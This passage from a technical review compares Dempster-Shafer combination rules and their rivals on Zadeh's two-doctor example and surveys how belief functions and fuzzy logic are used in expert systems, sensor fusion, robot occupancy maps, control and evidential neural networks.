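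Smarandache and Dezert's SDL rule is also proportional, but it pools the whole conflict before dividing it by the sets' total masses. It gives the tumour 0.0101, more than thirty times PCR5's value. Yamada's rule, which Daniel includes in a comparison of rival rules, lowers the tumour to 0.0003, much as PCR5 does. Daniel finds this counterintuitive too, since a tumour is the only disease that both doctors consider possible.

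Catherine Murphy's rule first averages the two mass functions, giving 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour. It then combines this average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources and twice for three. Here the result is about 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002. Combining the average with itself restores the reinforcement that plain averaging lacks.

PCR5 and Murphy's rule both produce what looks like an informed fifty-fifty judgement. A surgeon who sees only the result can't tell whether the two doctors contradicted each other or agreed that the odds were even, and distinguishing those cases was one of the main reasons for having belief functions.

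The table below compares the rules on the doctors' numbers and on four properties. The third column shows whether merging reports one at a time gives the same result in any order. An empty report has all its mass on the frame. A rule reinforces agreement if combining two sources that each give 0.8 to the same set and 0.2 to the frame gives that set more than 0.8.

| Rule | The two doctors | Any order | Ignores an empty report | Leaves a repeated report unchanged | Reinforces agreement |
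|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | T 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Smets | ∅ 0.9999, T 0.0001 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Yager | Θ 0.9999, T 0.0001 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Dubois-Prade | {M, C} 0.9801, {M, T} 0.0099, {C, T} 0.0099, T 0.0001 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Disjunctive | same as Dubois-Prade | yes | no | no | no |
| PCR5 | M 0.49985, C 0.49985, T 0.0003 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Plain average | M 0.495, C 0.495, T 0.01 | no | no | yes | no |
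| Murphy | M 0.4999, C 0.4999, T 0.0002 | no | no | no | yes |
| Cautious | M 0.4975, C 0.4975, T 0.005 | yes | not always | yes | no |

The cautious rule in the last row is for sources that share evidence. It gives no result unless each doctor leaves some mass on the frame, so its figures assume a tiny amount.

### The order of arrival

Dempster's rule is associative, meaning that the grouping of its inputs doesn't affect the result, so a hospital can merge reports as they come in and keep only the running result. Most rules that redistribute the conflict are not associative, because once they have moved the conflicting mass to a new set, they combine it with later reports as if it were ordinary evidence.

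Yager's rule can give different results when the same reports are merged one at a time in a different order. Suppose a third doctor repeats the first doctor's report of 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a tumour. Merging the first two reports leaves almost total ignorance, so adding the third gives meningitis 0.99. If the two matching reports are merged first and the dissenting one last, meningitis gets 0, concussion 0.02 and the frame 0.98. Murphy's rule also depends on the order, but less strongly, giving meningitis 0.90 in the first order and 0.50 in the second.

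The remedy is to store all the original reports and merge them in one step. Smarandache and Dezert extend the general formula to any number of sources for this purpose. Murphy's rule then gives meningitis 0.89 and concussion 0.11, which is sensible given the two-to-one majority. An engineer can easily repair Yager's rule by running Smets's associative rule throughout and moving the mass on the empty set to the frame at the end. But the repaired rule puts 0.999999 on the frame, so the third doctor's support for meningitis has no effect.

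Storing everything also takes more computing time. If each of ten sources puts mass on four sets, the full table has more than a million cells, and each new report requires a new table. Dempster's rule only needs to combine the running result with the new report. The difference matters most for sensors that report many times a second.

### Overlapping sources

All the rules so far, apart from averaging, multiply masses and so count a repeated report twice. Whether that is a mistake depends on where the reports came from. Daniel gives the example of a physician who takes two X-rays in one session in case the first is blurred. The two pictures are one piece of evidence, whereas an X-ray and a laboratory test are two. Comparing the masses can't settle this, because a weather forecast, a postcard and a newspaper photograph might all indicate sunshine in Brest on 1 April 1910 to exactly the same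 degree and still be three separate arguments.

Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, designed the cautious rule for sources that are reliable but may share evidence to an unknown extent. It relies on breaking a mass function down into simple reports, each of which supports a single set A to degree 1 − w(A) and leaves w(A) on the frame. A weight of 1 means no support, and a weight near 0 means strong support. The weights follow from the commonalities q, where q(B) is the total mass on the sets that contain B:

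w(A) = product of q(B)^((−1)^(|B| − |A| + 1)) over all sets B that contain A

Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights for each set, while the cautious rule takes the smaller weight and then recombines the simple reports. If two reports each put 0.8 on "valve or seal", each has a weight of 0.2 (1 − 0.8). Dempster's rule multiplies the weights to get 0.04, so the belief rises to 0.96. The cautious rule keeps the weight at 0.2, so the belief stays at 0.8.

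In Smets's example, one investigator heard witnesses 1 and 2, and the other heard witnesses 2 and 3. If the three witnesses support three different sets, the minimum counts each witness once, which is correct. If witnesses 1 and 3 support the same set, however, the rule keeps only the stronger of the two, although their testimonies are separate. It cannot distinguish agreement between separate sources from agreement due to shared evidence, so it gives no extra weight to either.

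The doctors' result in the table has the same explanation. Dempster's rule ranks the tumour first because both doctors consider it possible. The cautious rule counts their support for the tumour only once, as if it came from a single source, and meningitis and concussion remain far ahead. If the reports are independent, the cautious rule loses information.

A weight can also exceed 1, which Smets interpreted as a debt of belief, a reason not to believe something until enough evidence outweighs it. In Denœux's example, restated here for the pump, a source puts 0.3 on "valve or seal", 0.5 on "seal or bearing" and 0.2 on the whole frame of possible faults. The source gives the seal no belief of its own, although it belongs to both smaller sets. Combining two independent simple reports, one for each of those sets, would give the seal some belief, so the seal gets a weight of 7/4 to cancel it.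 An empty report has weights of 1 everywhere. If the engineer merges it with this source, taking the minimum replaces 7/4 with 1, and the belief in a failed seal jumps from 0 to 0.43 without any new evidence.

Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, consider it natural for a rule to ignore empty reports. They prove that, of the rules that do so and combine these weights set by set, Smets's rule commits its user to the least. This argument for his rule doesn't depend on any example. They concede that rules with weaker foundations can still be useful, for instance for merging the outputs of several classifiers.

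The rule also requires each source to leave some mass on the frame, because otherwise some of the commonalities are 0 and the weights involve division by zero. Denœux replies that real evidence is never fully conclusive, so even a coin that looks fair deserves a little mass on "heads or tails". Zhou and colleagues still count this requirement as a drawback, since it means the rule does not apply directly to ordinary probabilities. This is one of their reasons for combining degrees of possibility instead. They also list a counterpart by Denœux, the "bold" rule, which modifies the disjunctive rule in the same way and is meant for overlapping sources when only one of them needs to be reliable.

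### How much do two reports conflict?

κ is a poor measure of disagreement, although researchers often use it to decide when to distrust Dempster's rule. Suppose two sources give identical reports, each spreading its mass evenly over five answers, 0.2 each. The products on matching answers total 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so κ is 0.8. A third identical report raises it to 0.96. This also undermines the open-world reading, because Smets's rule would put 0.96 on "none of the listed answers" even though each source divided all its mass evenly among the listed answers.

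κ is high here because it is computed as if the two sources drew their answers independently. Cattaneo, in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, considers every way of pairing one source's masses with the other's that keeps each source's totals. He then asks how little conflict any such pairing can have. The answer has a simple form:

least conflict = the largest value, over all propositions A, of Bel₁(A) − Pl₂(A)

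The first pump sensor gives "valve or seal" a belief of 0.8, but only 0.5 of the second sensor's mass is compatible with it. At least 0.3 of the first sensor's support must therefore be paired with sets that contradict it, however the masses are paired. Cattaneo proves that some pairing always reaches this minimum.

| Reports | κ | Least conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical even distributions over five answers | 0.8 | 0 |
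| The clashing pump sensors | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The two doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The 0.3 for the sensors matches Zadeh's database tables, where at least three rows out of ten had to clash. His test for whether evidence can be combined is equivalent to checking whether the least possible conflict is 0. Destercke and Dubois cite Chateauneuf's proof that the least conflict is 0 exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability no lower than either source's belief in it.

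Cattaneo also suggests combining reports by the pairing of masses with the least conflict when the independence of the sources is in doubt. This leaves a repeated report unchanged, but it still makes the tumour certain in Zadeh's example. The pairing matches the doctors' two 0.01 masses for a tumour and sets 0.99 for meningitis against 0.99 for concussion, and normalising then removes the conflicting 0.99. Denœux reports Cattaneo's proof that no rule that pairs masses can both be associative and leave repeated reports unchanged. The cautious rule can have both properties because it doesn't pair masses.

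### Change the rule or change the model

Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe presented their general formula in 2002 to manage conflict. They observed that κ grows with the number of sources, so merging many sources requires a policy for the conflicting mass. They proposed dividing that mass to suit the application. In a comment published the same year, Rolf Haenni questioned whether such alternatives to Dempster's rule were real alternatives. He thought the fault usually lay in the description of the problem, for example in a frame with a missing answer or in sources treated as more reliable than they are. He proposed correcting the description and keeping the rule. In his 2005 reply to Zadeh, he applied the same principle to the two doctors.

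Some of the rival rules are Dempster's rule applied to a larger question, which strengthens Haenni's position. We can enlarge the frame to cover both the patient's disease and which doctors are right. Each doctor's report then means that the disease is in a given set if that doctor is right. We add a third report, which says only that at least one doctor is right. For any pair of sets F from the first report and G from the second, the disease is in F if only the first doctor is right, in G if only the second is, and in their intersection if both are. Since we don't know which case holds, we can conclude only that the disease is in the union of F and G. Combining all three reports by Dempster's rule therefore gives the disjunctive rule, and a similar enlargement gives discounting.

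Dubois and Prade's rule is harder to fit into this scheme because its assumptions about the sources change from one cell of the table to the next. They had a different objection to relying on one rule. Pichon and Denœux quote them as calling such reliance "not very fortunate" for artificial intelligence, which tries to imitate human minds and so needs some flexibility.

Daniel thinks the rival rules are appropriate when an analyst has no record of either doctor's reliability, since Dempster's rule is then no longer justified and there is no rate to use for discounting. But an analyst who chooses a rule in ignorance still makes an assumption about the doctors, and that assumption is harder to see than a discount rate. Anyone who picks Yager's rule assumes that a clash makes both reports worthless. Anyone who averages the reports assumes, as in the Cambridge example, that exactly one of them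 applies.

Even supporters of new rules choose a rule based on assumptions like these. Smarandache, in *An In-Depth Look at Information Fusion Rules*, concludes that no single rule suits every application. He recommends taking intersections if all the sources are reliable, an "exactly one of them" rule if one is reliable, and total ignorance if none are.

In *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, Pichon, Destercke and Burger describe a calculation for choosing what to assume about sources when the analyst knows little about them. The analyst lists possible assumptions, compares how specific and how free of contradiction the result of each one is, and looks for an acceptable balance. Assuming that both doctors are right gives a very specific but almost entirely contradictory result, while assuming that at least one is right gives a result that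 is free of contradiction but vague. The method keeps the assumption in view, as Haenni wanted, and uses the conflict to guide the choice, as Lefevre and his colleagues wanted. But because the analyst uses the reports to choose the assumption by which they are judged, two sources that share a mistake will look reliable.

### Principles for any framework

The literature had by then accumulated a great many rules, each with its own counterexamples. *Toward a General Framework for Information Fusion*, a 2013 paper by Dubois, Liu, Ma and Prade, remarks that researchers usually justified a new rule by pointing to cases where an older one behaved badly, and laid down axioms that made sense only in their own framework. In a longer paper, Dubois, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *The basic principles of uncertain information fusion*, propose principles meant to hold for plain sets, possibility distributions,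 belief functions and sets of probabilities alike. Naderian (2022), in *Situation Theory and Channel theory as a Unified Framework*, lists six of them. For plain sets they come to roughly this:

- Unanimity: an answer that every source allows stays possible, and one that every source excludes stays excluded.
- Consistency enforcement: the result is never a contradiction.
- Optimism: we assume that as many sources are right as the reports permit.
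- Fairness: the result keeps something from every source.
- Insensitivity to vacuous information: empty reports change nothing.
- Minimal commitment: the result claims no more than the other principles require.

Associativity is not among the six, so the property that most rival rules lose counts for nothing here.

Two simple cases show how the rules differ. In the first, one doctor is certain of meningitis and the other of concussion. Dempster's rule gives no result, and Smets's gives a contradiction. Yager's rule makes a tumour possible again although both doctors exclude it, which violates unanimity. PCR5, averaging and Murphy's rule all assign one half to each doctor's diagnosis, which goes further than either report supports. Dubois and Prade's rule and the disjunctive rule give "meningitis or concussion", as the principles require. In the second case, two infallible sensors report "valve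 or seal" and "seal or bearing". The optimism principle requires "seal", the only part in both reports. Dubois and Prade's rule gives this result, but the disjunctive rule leaves all three parts possible.

Among the rules in the table, only Dubois and Prade's passes both tests. The adaptive rule of possibility theory also passes them. This is unsurprising, since two of the four people who wrote the principles also devised these two rules. With partial masses, Dubois and Prade's rule still multiplies as if the sources were independent. If they share evidence, the result is stronger than minimal commitment allows.

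With three or more sources, the order of merging matters again. Suppose the reports are "valve or seal", "seal" and "bearing". Merging them pairwise in that order gives "seal or bearing", but merging the last two first gives "seal". The 2016 paper finds that its principles justify the method of maximal consistent subsets, which combines all the reports at once. The method finds every group of sources that can be right together and to which no other source can be added without conflict. It then intersects the reports within each group and takes the union of the results. Here the first two sources form one group and the third forms another, so the answer is "seal or bearing" in any order.

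That justification holds if each set contains the answers a source does not rule out. Dubois and his colleagues point out that a set can instead contain the answers a source finds most plausible, and that this changes which rule is appropriate. In Zadeh's example, the first doctor does not rule out meningitis or a tumour, and the second does not rule out concussion or a tumour, so the optimistic rule selects the tumour, as Dempster's rule does. But the first doctor finds meningitis most plausible and the second finds concussion most plausible. If the sets contain only these diseases, the doctors can't both be right, and if one of them is, the tumour is ruled out.

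## Expert systems, control and sensor fusion

Engineers first had to choose between these theories when they built expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the organism causing an infection. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly not this organism) to 1 (certainly this one). Gordon and MYCIN's main designer, Shortliffe, proposed replacing this approach with Dempster's rule for merging the evidence in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a chapter of a 1984 book about the program.

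### Replacing MYCIN's certainty factors

Their leading example is a patient with jaundice from blocked bile flow. The physician considers four causes. Hepatitis and cirrhosis lie inside the liver, and a gallstone and pancreatic cancer lie outside it. One finding supports a cause inside the liver to degree 0.6, without favouring either disease. A second counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, which amounts to support for the other three causes together:

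| | Cirrhosis, gallstone or cancer: 0.7 | Any of the four: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.6 | cirrhosis: 0.42 | hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
| Any of the four: 0.4 | cirrhosis, gallstone or cancer: 0.28 | any of the four: 0.12 |

Cirrhosis now has a belief of 0.42, although neither finding singled it out. A third finding then supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. This conflicts with the masses of 0.42 and 0.28, so κ = 0.8 × (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.56. After rescaling, the masses are 0.55 for hepatitis, 0.19 for cirrhosis, 0.08 for "hepatitis or cirrhosis", 0.13 for the set of three causes other than hepatitis, and 0.05 for the whole frame. Hepatitis has a belief of only 0.55 and a plausibility of 0.68, but the belief that the trouble is inside the liver is 0.82. The physician can therefore be fairly sure that the disease is in the liver without being sure which disease it is.

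MYCIN had no good way to record a finding that suggested Enterobacteriaceae, a whole family of bacteria, because its certainty factors applied to single organisms. Gordon and Shortliffe admit that the rules instead listed the family's members with varying factors "based more on guesswork than on solid data". Doctors often choose a drug for the family as a whole.

The two methods also treat contradictory findings differently. If one rule supports an organism to degree 0.4 and another counts against it to degree 0.8, MYCIN's formula gives

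(0.4 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.4) = −0.67

and the support disappears. Dempster's rule gives 0.12 for the organism, 0.71 against it and 0.18 to neither. If both rules have strength 0.8, MYCIN returns 0, the same as if it had no evidence at all, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.44 to each side. When the rules agree, the methods match. Supporting rules of 0.4 and 0.7 make 0.82 either way.

Dempster's rule also lets evidence about one organism change the belief in others. In a second example, eight rules apply to three candidate organisms. Two of the rules support streptococcus, to degrees 0.4 and 0.3, which MYCIN would combine to 0.58. Most of the other rules count against the other two organisms, and under Dempster's rule this raises the belief in streptococcus to 0.70.

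Gordon and Shortliffe had not implemented their proposal in MYCIN, so they had no diagnostic results to report. They also expected it to be difficult to compute. Each MYCIN rule supported or opposed a single organism, and Barnett had found a method for such rules whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of organisms. But these rules make no use of the theory's ability to support a whole family of organisms. Gordon and Shortliffe expected rules about families to make the computation grow exponentially. Their approximation for trees, and then Shafer and Logan's exact method, addressed this problem a little later.

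The requirement that exactly one answer be true was another obstacle. MYCIN met it by treating each organism found in a patient as a separate question. INTERNIST, a program for general medicine, covered about 600 diseases, and a patient can have several at once. A frame listing every combination would have 2⁶⁰⁰ members, so Gordon and Shortliffe suggested dividing the diseases into groups of competing diagnoses instead.

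### Sensors that recognise classes

Sensor evidence often fits several possibilities without distinguishing between them, and MYCIN's rules handled such evidence badly. A receiver may pick up a radar signal that several types of aircraft emit, and a motion detector may register something warm that could be a person or a deer. SAE International's *Using Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Personnel Intrusion Detection* (2017) describes a US Army method for merging data from ultrasonic and infrared sensors, which measure different things. The method reduces each sensor's signal to a point in a feature space and assigns mass based on the point's distance from known examples. It distributes the mass over a tree of classes that starts with the whole frame, representing complete uncertainty, and branches into narrower classes.

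Peri (2001) describes a Johns Hopkins system that matched reports of intercepted radar emissions to existing radar tracks and combined the evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory to classify the targets. The emission data were simulated, and the team still planned to compare the classifier with a Bayesian one.

El-Mahassni works through a similar case for computer networks, where a sensor may detect an attack without identifying its type. One sensor assigns 0.2 to attack 1, 0.2 to attack 2, 0.2 to "1 or 2" and 0.1 to "1 or 3", and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. The other spreads its mass over all seven possible sets of attacks, with the most, 0.3, on "1 or 2". Dempster's rule, followed by conversion to pignistic probabilities, gives 0.42, 0.43 and 0.15 for the three attacks. The disjunctive rule gives 0.38, 0.37 and 0.26. The most probable attack changes only because the first two are almost tied.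 The probability of attack 3 changes much more, so an operator who defends against any attack above 0.2 would defend against attack 3 only under the disjunctive rule.

### Maps of occupied space

Mobile robots commonly divide the floor into square cells and record whether each one is occupied. A Bayesian map stores one probability per cell. A cell that no sensor beam has reached stays at 0.5, and a cell with equally strong readings for "occupied" and "free" returns to 0.5.

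An evidential map stores three masses per cell, on "occupied", on "free" and on the frame. A cell without readings has a mass of 1 on the frame. If each reading puts 0.5 on either "occupied" or "free" and leaves 0.5 on the frame, a cell with five readings of each kind has 0.49 on "occupied", 0.49 on "free" and 0.02 on the frame. The pignistic probability of "occupied" is 0.5 in both cells, but the robot should treat them differently. It needs to explore the first, while the second may be the edge of a wall or a place where people walk past.

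In *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) prove that the mass on the frame falls with every informative reading, whether or not it agrees with earlier ones. This mass can therefore identify unexplored cells but not moving objects. To detect moving objects, Moras and colleagues had used the conflict κ between successive readings, which rises when a cell that was free suddenly appears occupied.

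Berlenko and Krinkin also tested whether evidential maps are more accurate. In earlier comparisons, the strength of each reading was chosen separately for the two methods, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the combination rule or from its inputs. In Berlenko and Krinkin's own first trial, with three simulated robots, belief functions drew boundaries 12% sharper than the Bayesian map did, but 22% less sharp once both methods gave each single reading the same pignistic probability.

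With matched readings, the Bayesian map did better on every measure in all 15 simulated runs, and it was slightly more accurate on two sets of laser scans from real buildings. Across the simulations and the real data, the differences were between 0.001 and 0.022 on scales from 0 to 1. A route planner performed equally well with either map. But when Berlenko and Krinkin matched the readings by plausibility instead, in simulations with one robot, belief functions gave sharper boundaries and lower errors in all 15 runs.

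They attribute the Bayesian lead mainly to Dempster's normalisation. The way they matched the mass functions to the Bayesian probabilities is a likelier cause, because normalisation divides all the masses by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged. In their set-up, an "occupied" reading has a Bayesian probability of 0.88, or odds of 7.4 to 1. The matched mass function puts 0.76 on "occupied" and 0.24 on the frame, so the plausibilities are 1 and 0.24, a ratio of 4.2 to 1. Dempster's rule multiplies these ratios, so each further reading counts for less than it would under Bayes's theorem. A map that used plausibility for both the matching and the final probabilities would reproduce the Bayesian figures exactly, except where the software caps them.

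The main reason to build an evidential map is to distinguish unexplored cells from contradictory ones. Berlenko and Krinkin scored only single probabilities and did not test whether this distinction helps a robot explore better or avoid more collisions.

Ivanjko, Petrović and Brezak (2009), in *Experimental Comparison of Sonar Based Occupancy Grid Mapping Methods*, included a fuzzy map in their comparison. Their robot drove along a corridor with door niches, in an area of about 6 by 27 metres, and built maps from sonar echoes. The fuzzy method keeps one degree for "occupied" and another for "empty". Each degree can only rise, so a contradictory cell ends up with both degrees high and an unexplored cell keeps both at 0. The methods had these costs:

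| Map | Update time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.43 ms | 63 kB |
| Dempster-Shafer | 0.60 ms | 127 kB |
| Fuzzy | 0.65 ms | 190 kB |

The Bayesian, Dempster-Shafer and fuzzy methods were all fast enough for a navigation system with 100 milliseconds per cycle. Ivanjko and colleagues judged map quality by eye. They preferred the Dempster-Shafer map to the Bayesian one, which drew the door niches poorly, but found the Dempster-Shafer map weak at the ends of the corridor, where false echoes were common. They recommended the fuzzy map for robots with strict safety requirements because it enlarges obstacles. However, they gave the three methods different sensor settings, so the visible differences may come from those settings, as in Berlenko and Krinkin's first trial.

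### Fuzzy control

Fuzzy logic had its greatest practical success in control. Mamdani and Assilian tested fuzzy control on a small laboratory steam engine. A computer measured the boiler pressure and engine speed, and adjusted the heat and throttle by rules that a human operator had stated in words. They had meant the rules as the starting point for a controller that would learn, but the rules alone worked far better than they expected.

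Around 1980, Lauritz Holmblad and Jens-Jørgen Østergaard applied fuzzy control to cement kilns in Denmark. Conditions inside a kiln are hard to measure or model, and experienced operators ran the kilns by rules of thumb that could be turned into fuzzy rules with little change. Holmblad and Østergaard reported slightly better results than human operators achieved, with somewhat lower fuel use.

The subway in Sendai, Japan, opened in 1987 with a fuzzy controller from Hitachi that drove the trains. The controller's engineers reported more accurate stops, a smoother ride and energy savings of about 10%. It predicted the effect of each possible command, rated the predictions by fuzzy criteria for safety, comfort and accuracy, and chose the best command. Part of the gain may therefore come from prediction, which does not require fuzzy logic.

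These tasks suit fuzzy logic because their inputs are known and only the rules are vague. A thermometer gives the casing temperature, and the designer has to decide what "hot" means. Feedback then corrects many errors in that decision. In the earlier example of the flooding pit, the controller used the minimum for "and" and ran the pump at 60% when the water stood at 1.8 metres. With the product, it ran the pump at about 65%. If the inflow needs a speed of 65% and the other readings stay the same, the product keeps the water at about 1.8 metres. With the minimum, the water rises and the rule for high water fires more strongly, until the level settles at about 2.2 metres. The choice between the two connectives, which logicians have argued over at length, changes the water level here by about 40 centimetres.

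Diagnosis seldom allows such corrections, since a surgeon who operates for the wrong disease cannot adjust the decision a second later. Fuzzy controllers also treat their inputs as accurate. If the water gauge sticks at 1.8 metres, the controller keeps the pump at 60% while the pit floods, because none of its degrees represents doubt about the gauge. The kilns and trains are evidence that vague rules can steer a machine, which is compatible with Elkan's view that the controllers succeed because they use small sets of adjustable rules, but they don't show how to weigh unreliable evidence.

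### Detecting a signal

Few researchers have tested the two theories against each other on the same task. *A signal detection system based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Boston, 2000) describes a detector that decides whether a noisy waveform contains a signal. It combines evidence from several features of the waveform and can answer "signal", "no signal" or "uncertain". Simple functions with two adjustable parameters convert each feature into masses. Boston used simulated data to compare this detector with a Bayesian detector and a fuzzy detector that could also answer "uncertain".

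Changes in the parameters affected the Dempster-Shafer and fuzzy detectors in similar ways. When Boston adjusted them to classify the same number of waveforms correctly, the Dempster-Shafer detector made fewer errors and gave more uncertain answers, and he judged it superior. With equal numbers correct, it must have given one more uncertain answer for each error it avoided. His judgement therefore holds where an uncertain answer does less harm than an error, as it does if a technician can record the waveform again.

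Boston suggested that the detectors might differ because they represent different types of uncertainty or because they use different arithmetic, but his test could not distinguish between these explanations. A Bayesian detector can also return "uncertain", for example whenever its probability falls between 0.2 and 0.8. A full comparison would give all three detectors that option and compare their errors when they return "uncertain" equally often.

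An earlier study, *Comparison of techniques for combination of evidence in a signal detection task* (Boston, 1991), used recordings of the brainstem's electrical response to sounds. The Dempster-Shafer and fuzzy models both had lower error rates than discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, but left many waveforms uncertain. The fuzzy model seemed less sensitive to the exact shape of its functions, which matters when a designer has to guess them.

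In the simulations of *A comparison on information fusion methods for air target identification* (2005), a fuzzy method identified aircraft better than Bayesian, Dempster-Shafer and heuristic methods. Jeun and Younker (2015) found that Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer models led to the same decision in two numerical problems, one on identifying military targets and one on emergency-room diagnosis. The two models can also lead to different decisions, as in the tumour example with unequal prior probabilities. Together with the maps, these results suggest that the choice of input numbers matters at least as much as the choice of theory.

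### Memberships as masses

Some hybrids take those input numbers from fuzzy rules. Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2025), in *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems*, work with programs that evolve readable fuzzy rules from examples. When a new case arrives, several rules usually fit it to some degree, and the program has to merge their verdicts. Let μ be the degree to which the case fits a rule, and let v(c) be the share of the rule's training cases, weighted by fit, that belonged to class c. The rule's mass function is

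m({c}) = μ × v(c) for each class c

m(Θ) = 1 − μ

Suppose a rule covers pumps with a hot casing and a low-pitched noise, and 90% of its training cases were faulty. A pump that is hot to degree 0.7 and low-pitched to degree 0.4 fits the rule to degree 0.28, because Shiraishi and colleagues multiply the degrees for "and". The rule assigns a mass of 0.25 to "faulty", 0.03 to "sound" and 0.72 to the frame. The pump fits a second rule, about weak flow, to degree 0.8, and 75% of that rule's training cases were faulty, so the masses are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Dempster's rule combines the two sets of masses into 0.68 for "faulty", 0.17 for "sound" and 0.15 for the frame, which gives a pignistic probability of 0.76 for a fault.

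Shiraishi and colleagues tested the scheme on 30 real datasets against two older schemes, a weighted vote and a "single winner" that follows the best-fitting accurate rule. All three used the same evolved rules and differed only in how they merged them. The Dempster-Shafer scheme scored significantly better on new cases, on a measure that weights rare and common classes equally. It also put more mass on the frame in regions with few training examples, where a user should be cautious.

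The scheme's weak point is that its masses come from rules that were learned from the same training data and often overlap. These rules are not the distinct sources that Dempster's rule requires, so the scheme can count the same evidence twice. Its better scores show that it ranks the classes well, but not that its masses are trustworthy as degrees of belief.

The scheme also treats a degree of truth as a degree of reliability. A casing that is hot to degree 0.7 fits the word "hot" fairly well, but that does not show whether the thermometer works. In *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Maseleno, Hasan and Tuah (2015) instead derive masses from the similarity between membership functions, which the designer also chooses. They concede that how to obtain masses is "still an open issue".

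### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Sensor fusion remains the main use of belief functions outside neural networks. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses Dempster-Shafer theory to merge laser and radar readings into occupancy maps for controlling a self-driving car. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) combines reports from different sources with Dempster's rule. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) uses belief functions to classify aircraft and predict their intentions, and presents Yager's rule as the remedy for highly conflicting evidence.

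These are research systems. Bayesian maps are standard in everyday robotics, and Berlenko and Krinkin list GMapping, Google Cartographer and SLAM Toolbox among the widely used mapping programs that use Bayesian cell updates by default. A Bayesian cell needs one stored number and one addition per reading.

Hand-written expert systems based on belief functions continued on a small scale after MYCIN. Shiraishi and colleagues cite one from 2001 for valuing property and one from 2018 for detecting strokes. Fuzzy control has become a routine option for engineers, and MathWorks sells a toolbox for it alongside its conventional control software.

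## Neural networks that combine several sources

A neural network can learn to produce masses from examples, whereas a fuzzy-rule classifier computes them with a formula that its designer chose. Researchers have mostly used such networks for multi-view classification, in which a program classifies something from several views of it, such as a photograph, a depth scan and a caption of the same room. Each view usually has its own network, and a combination rule merges the outputs.

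### From outputs to evidence

Most classifiers end in a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. A blurred photograph gets such probabilities just as a sharp one does, and they don't show how much the network had to go on. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with outputs that serve as amounts of evidence. For each of K classes, the network returns a number eₖ that is zero or more. The other quantities follow from these numbers:

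αₖ = eₖ + 1  S = the sum of all the αₖ

bₖ = eₖ / S  u = K / S

The αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over class probabilities. Without evidence, every αₖ is 1 and the distribution is flat. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows around its average, which gives class k the probability αₖ/S.

The beliefs bₖ and the uncertainty u sum to 1, so the network in effect returns a mass function with bₖ on each single class and u on the whole frame. The average αₖ/S equals bₖ + u/K, which is Smets's pignistic probability. With three classes and evidence of 27, 0 and 0, S is 30, the uncertainty is 0.1, and the first class has a belief of 0.9 and a probability of 0.93.

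### Two confident views that disagree

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, merged such outputs by Dempster's rule. Because the only sets with mass are single classes and the frame, the rule reduces to a short formula, which Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Conquer*, use to detect faked images. Let the first view have beliefs bₖ and uncertainty u, and the second bₖ′ and u′:

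fused belief in class k = (bₖbₖ′ + bₖu′ + bₖ′u) / (1 − κ)

fused uncertainty = uu′ / (1 − κ)

Here κ is the sum of bᵢbⱼ′ over all pairs of different classes. Computation grows linearly with the number of classes, rather than exponentially as it does with general belief functions.

Suppose one view gives the first class a belief of 0.9, another gives the second class a belief of 0.9, and each has an uncertainty of 0.1. The conflict κ is then 0.81, and each class gets a fused belief of 0.09/0.19 = 0.47. The fused uncertainty is 0.01/0.19 = 0.05, about half that of either view alone, even though the two views contradict each other.

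Whatever the numbers, the fused uncertainty is at most the smaller of the two views' uncertainties, u and u′. The mass that survives, 1 − κ, includes every product in which the first view's mass lies on the frame, because the frame contradicts nothing. Those products add up to u, so 1 − κ is at least u, and the fused uncertainty is at most u′. By the same argument it is at most u. Kang and colleagues' claim that contradictory views raise the uncertainty is true only in comparison with views that agree, which would have given 0.01 here.

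This happens because u measures how much evidence there is, not how well it agrees. Converting the fused beliefs back into evidence gives 27 for the first class and 27 for the second, so the network has added the two views' evidence. κ measures the disagreement, but normalising discards it. The figures are the same for Zadeh's two doctors when the surgeon trusts each to degree 0.9.

The conflict is still visible in the class probabilities, which are now 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly probabilities are spread, rises from 0.27 for one view to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who monitored entropy instead of u would notice the problem.

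### A fuzzy alternative

Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, treat the network's outputs as membership degrees mₖ between 0 and 1, which do not have to sum to 1. Duan and colleagues average a class's membership and its necessity to get its credibility:

cₖ = (mₖ + 1 − the largest mₗ among the other classes l) / 2

The uncertainty is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability cₖ, averaged over the classes. It is 0 if every credibility is 0 or 1, and 1 if every credibility is one half.

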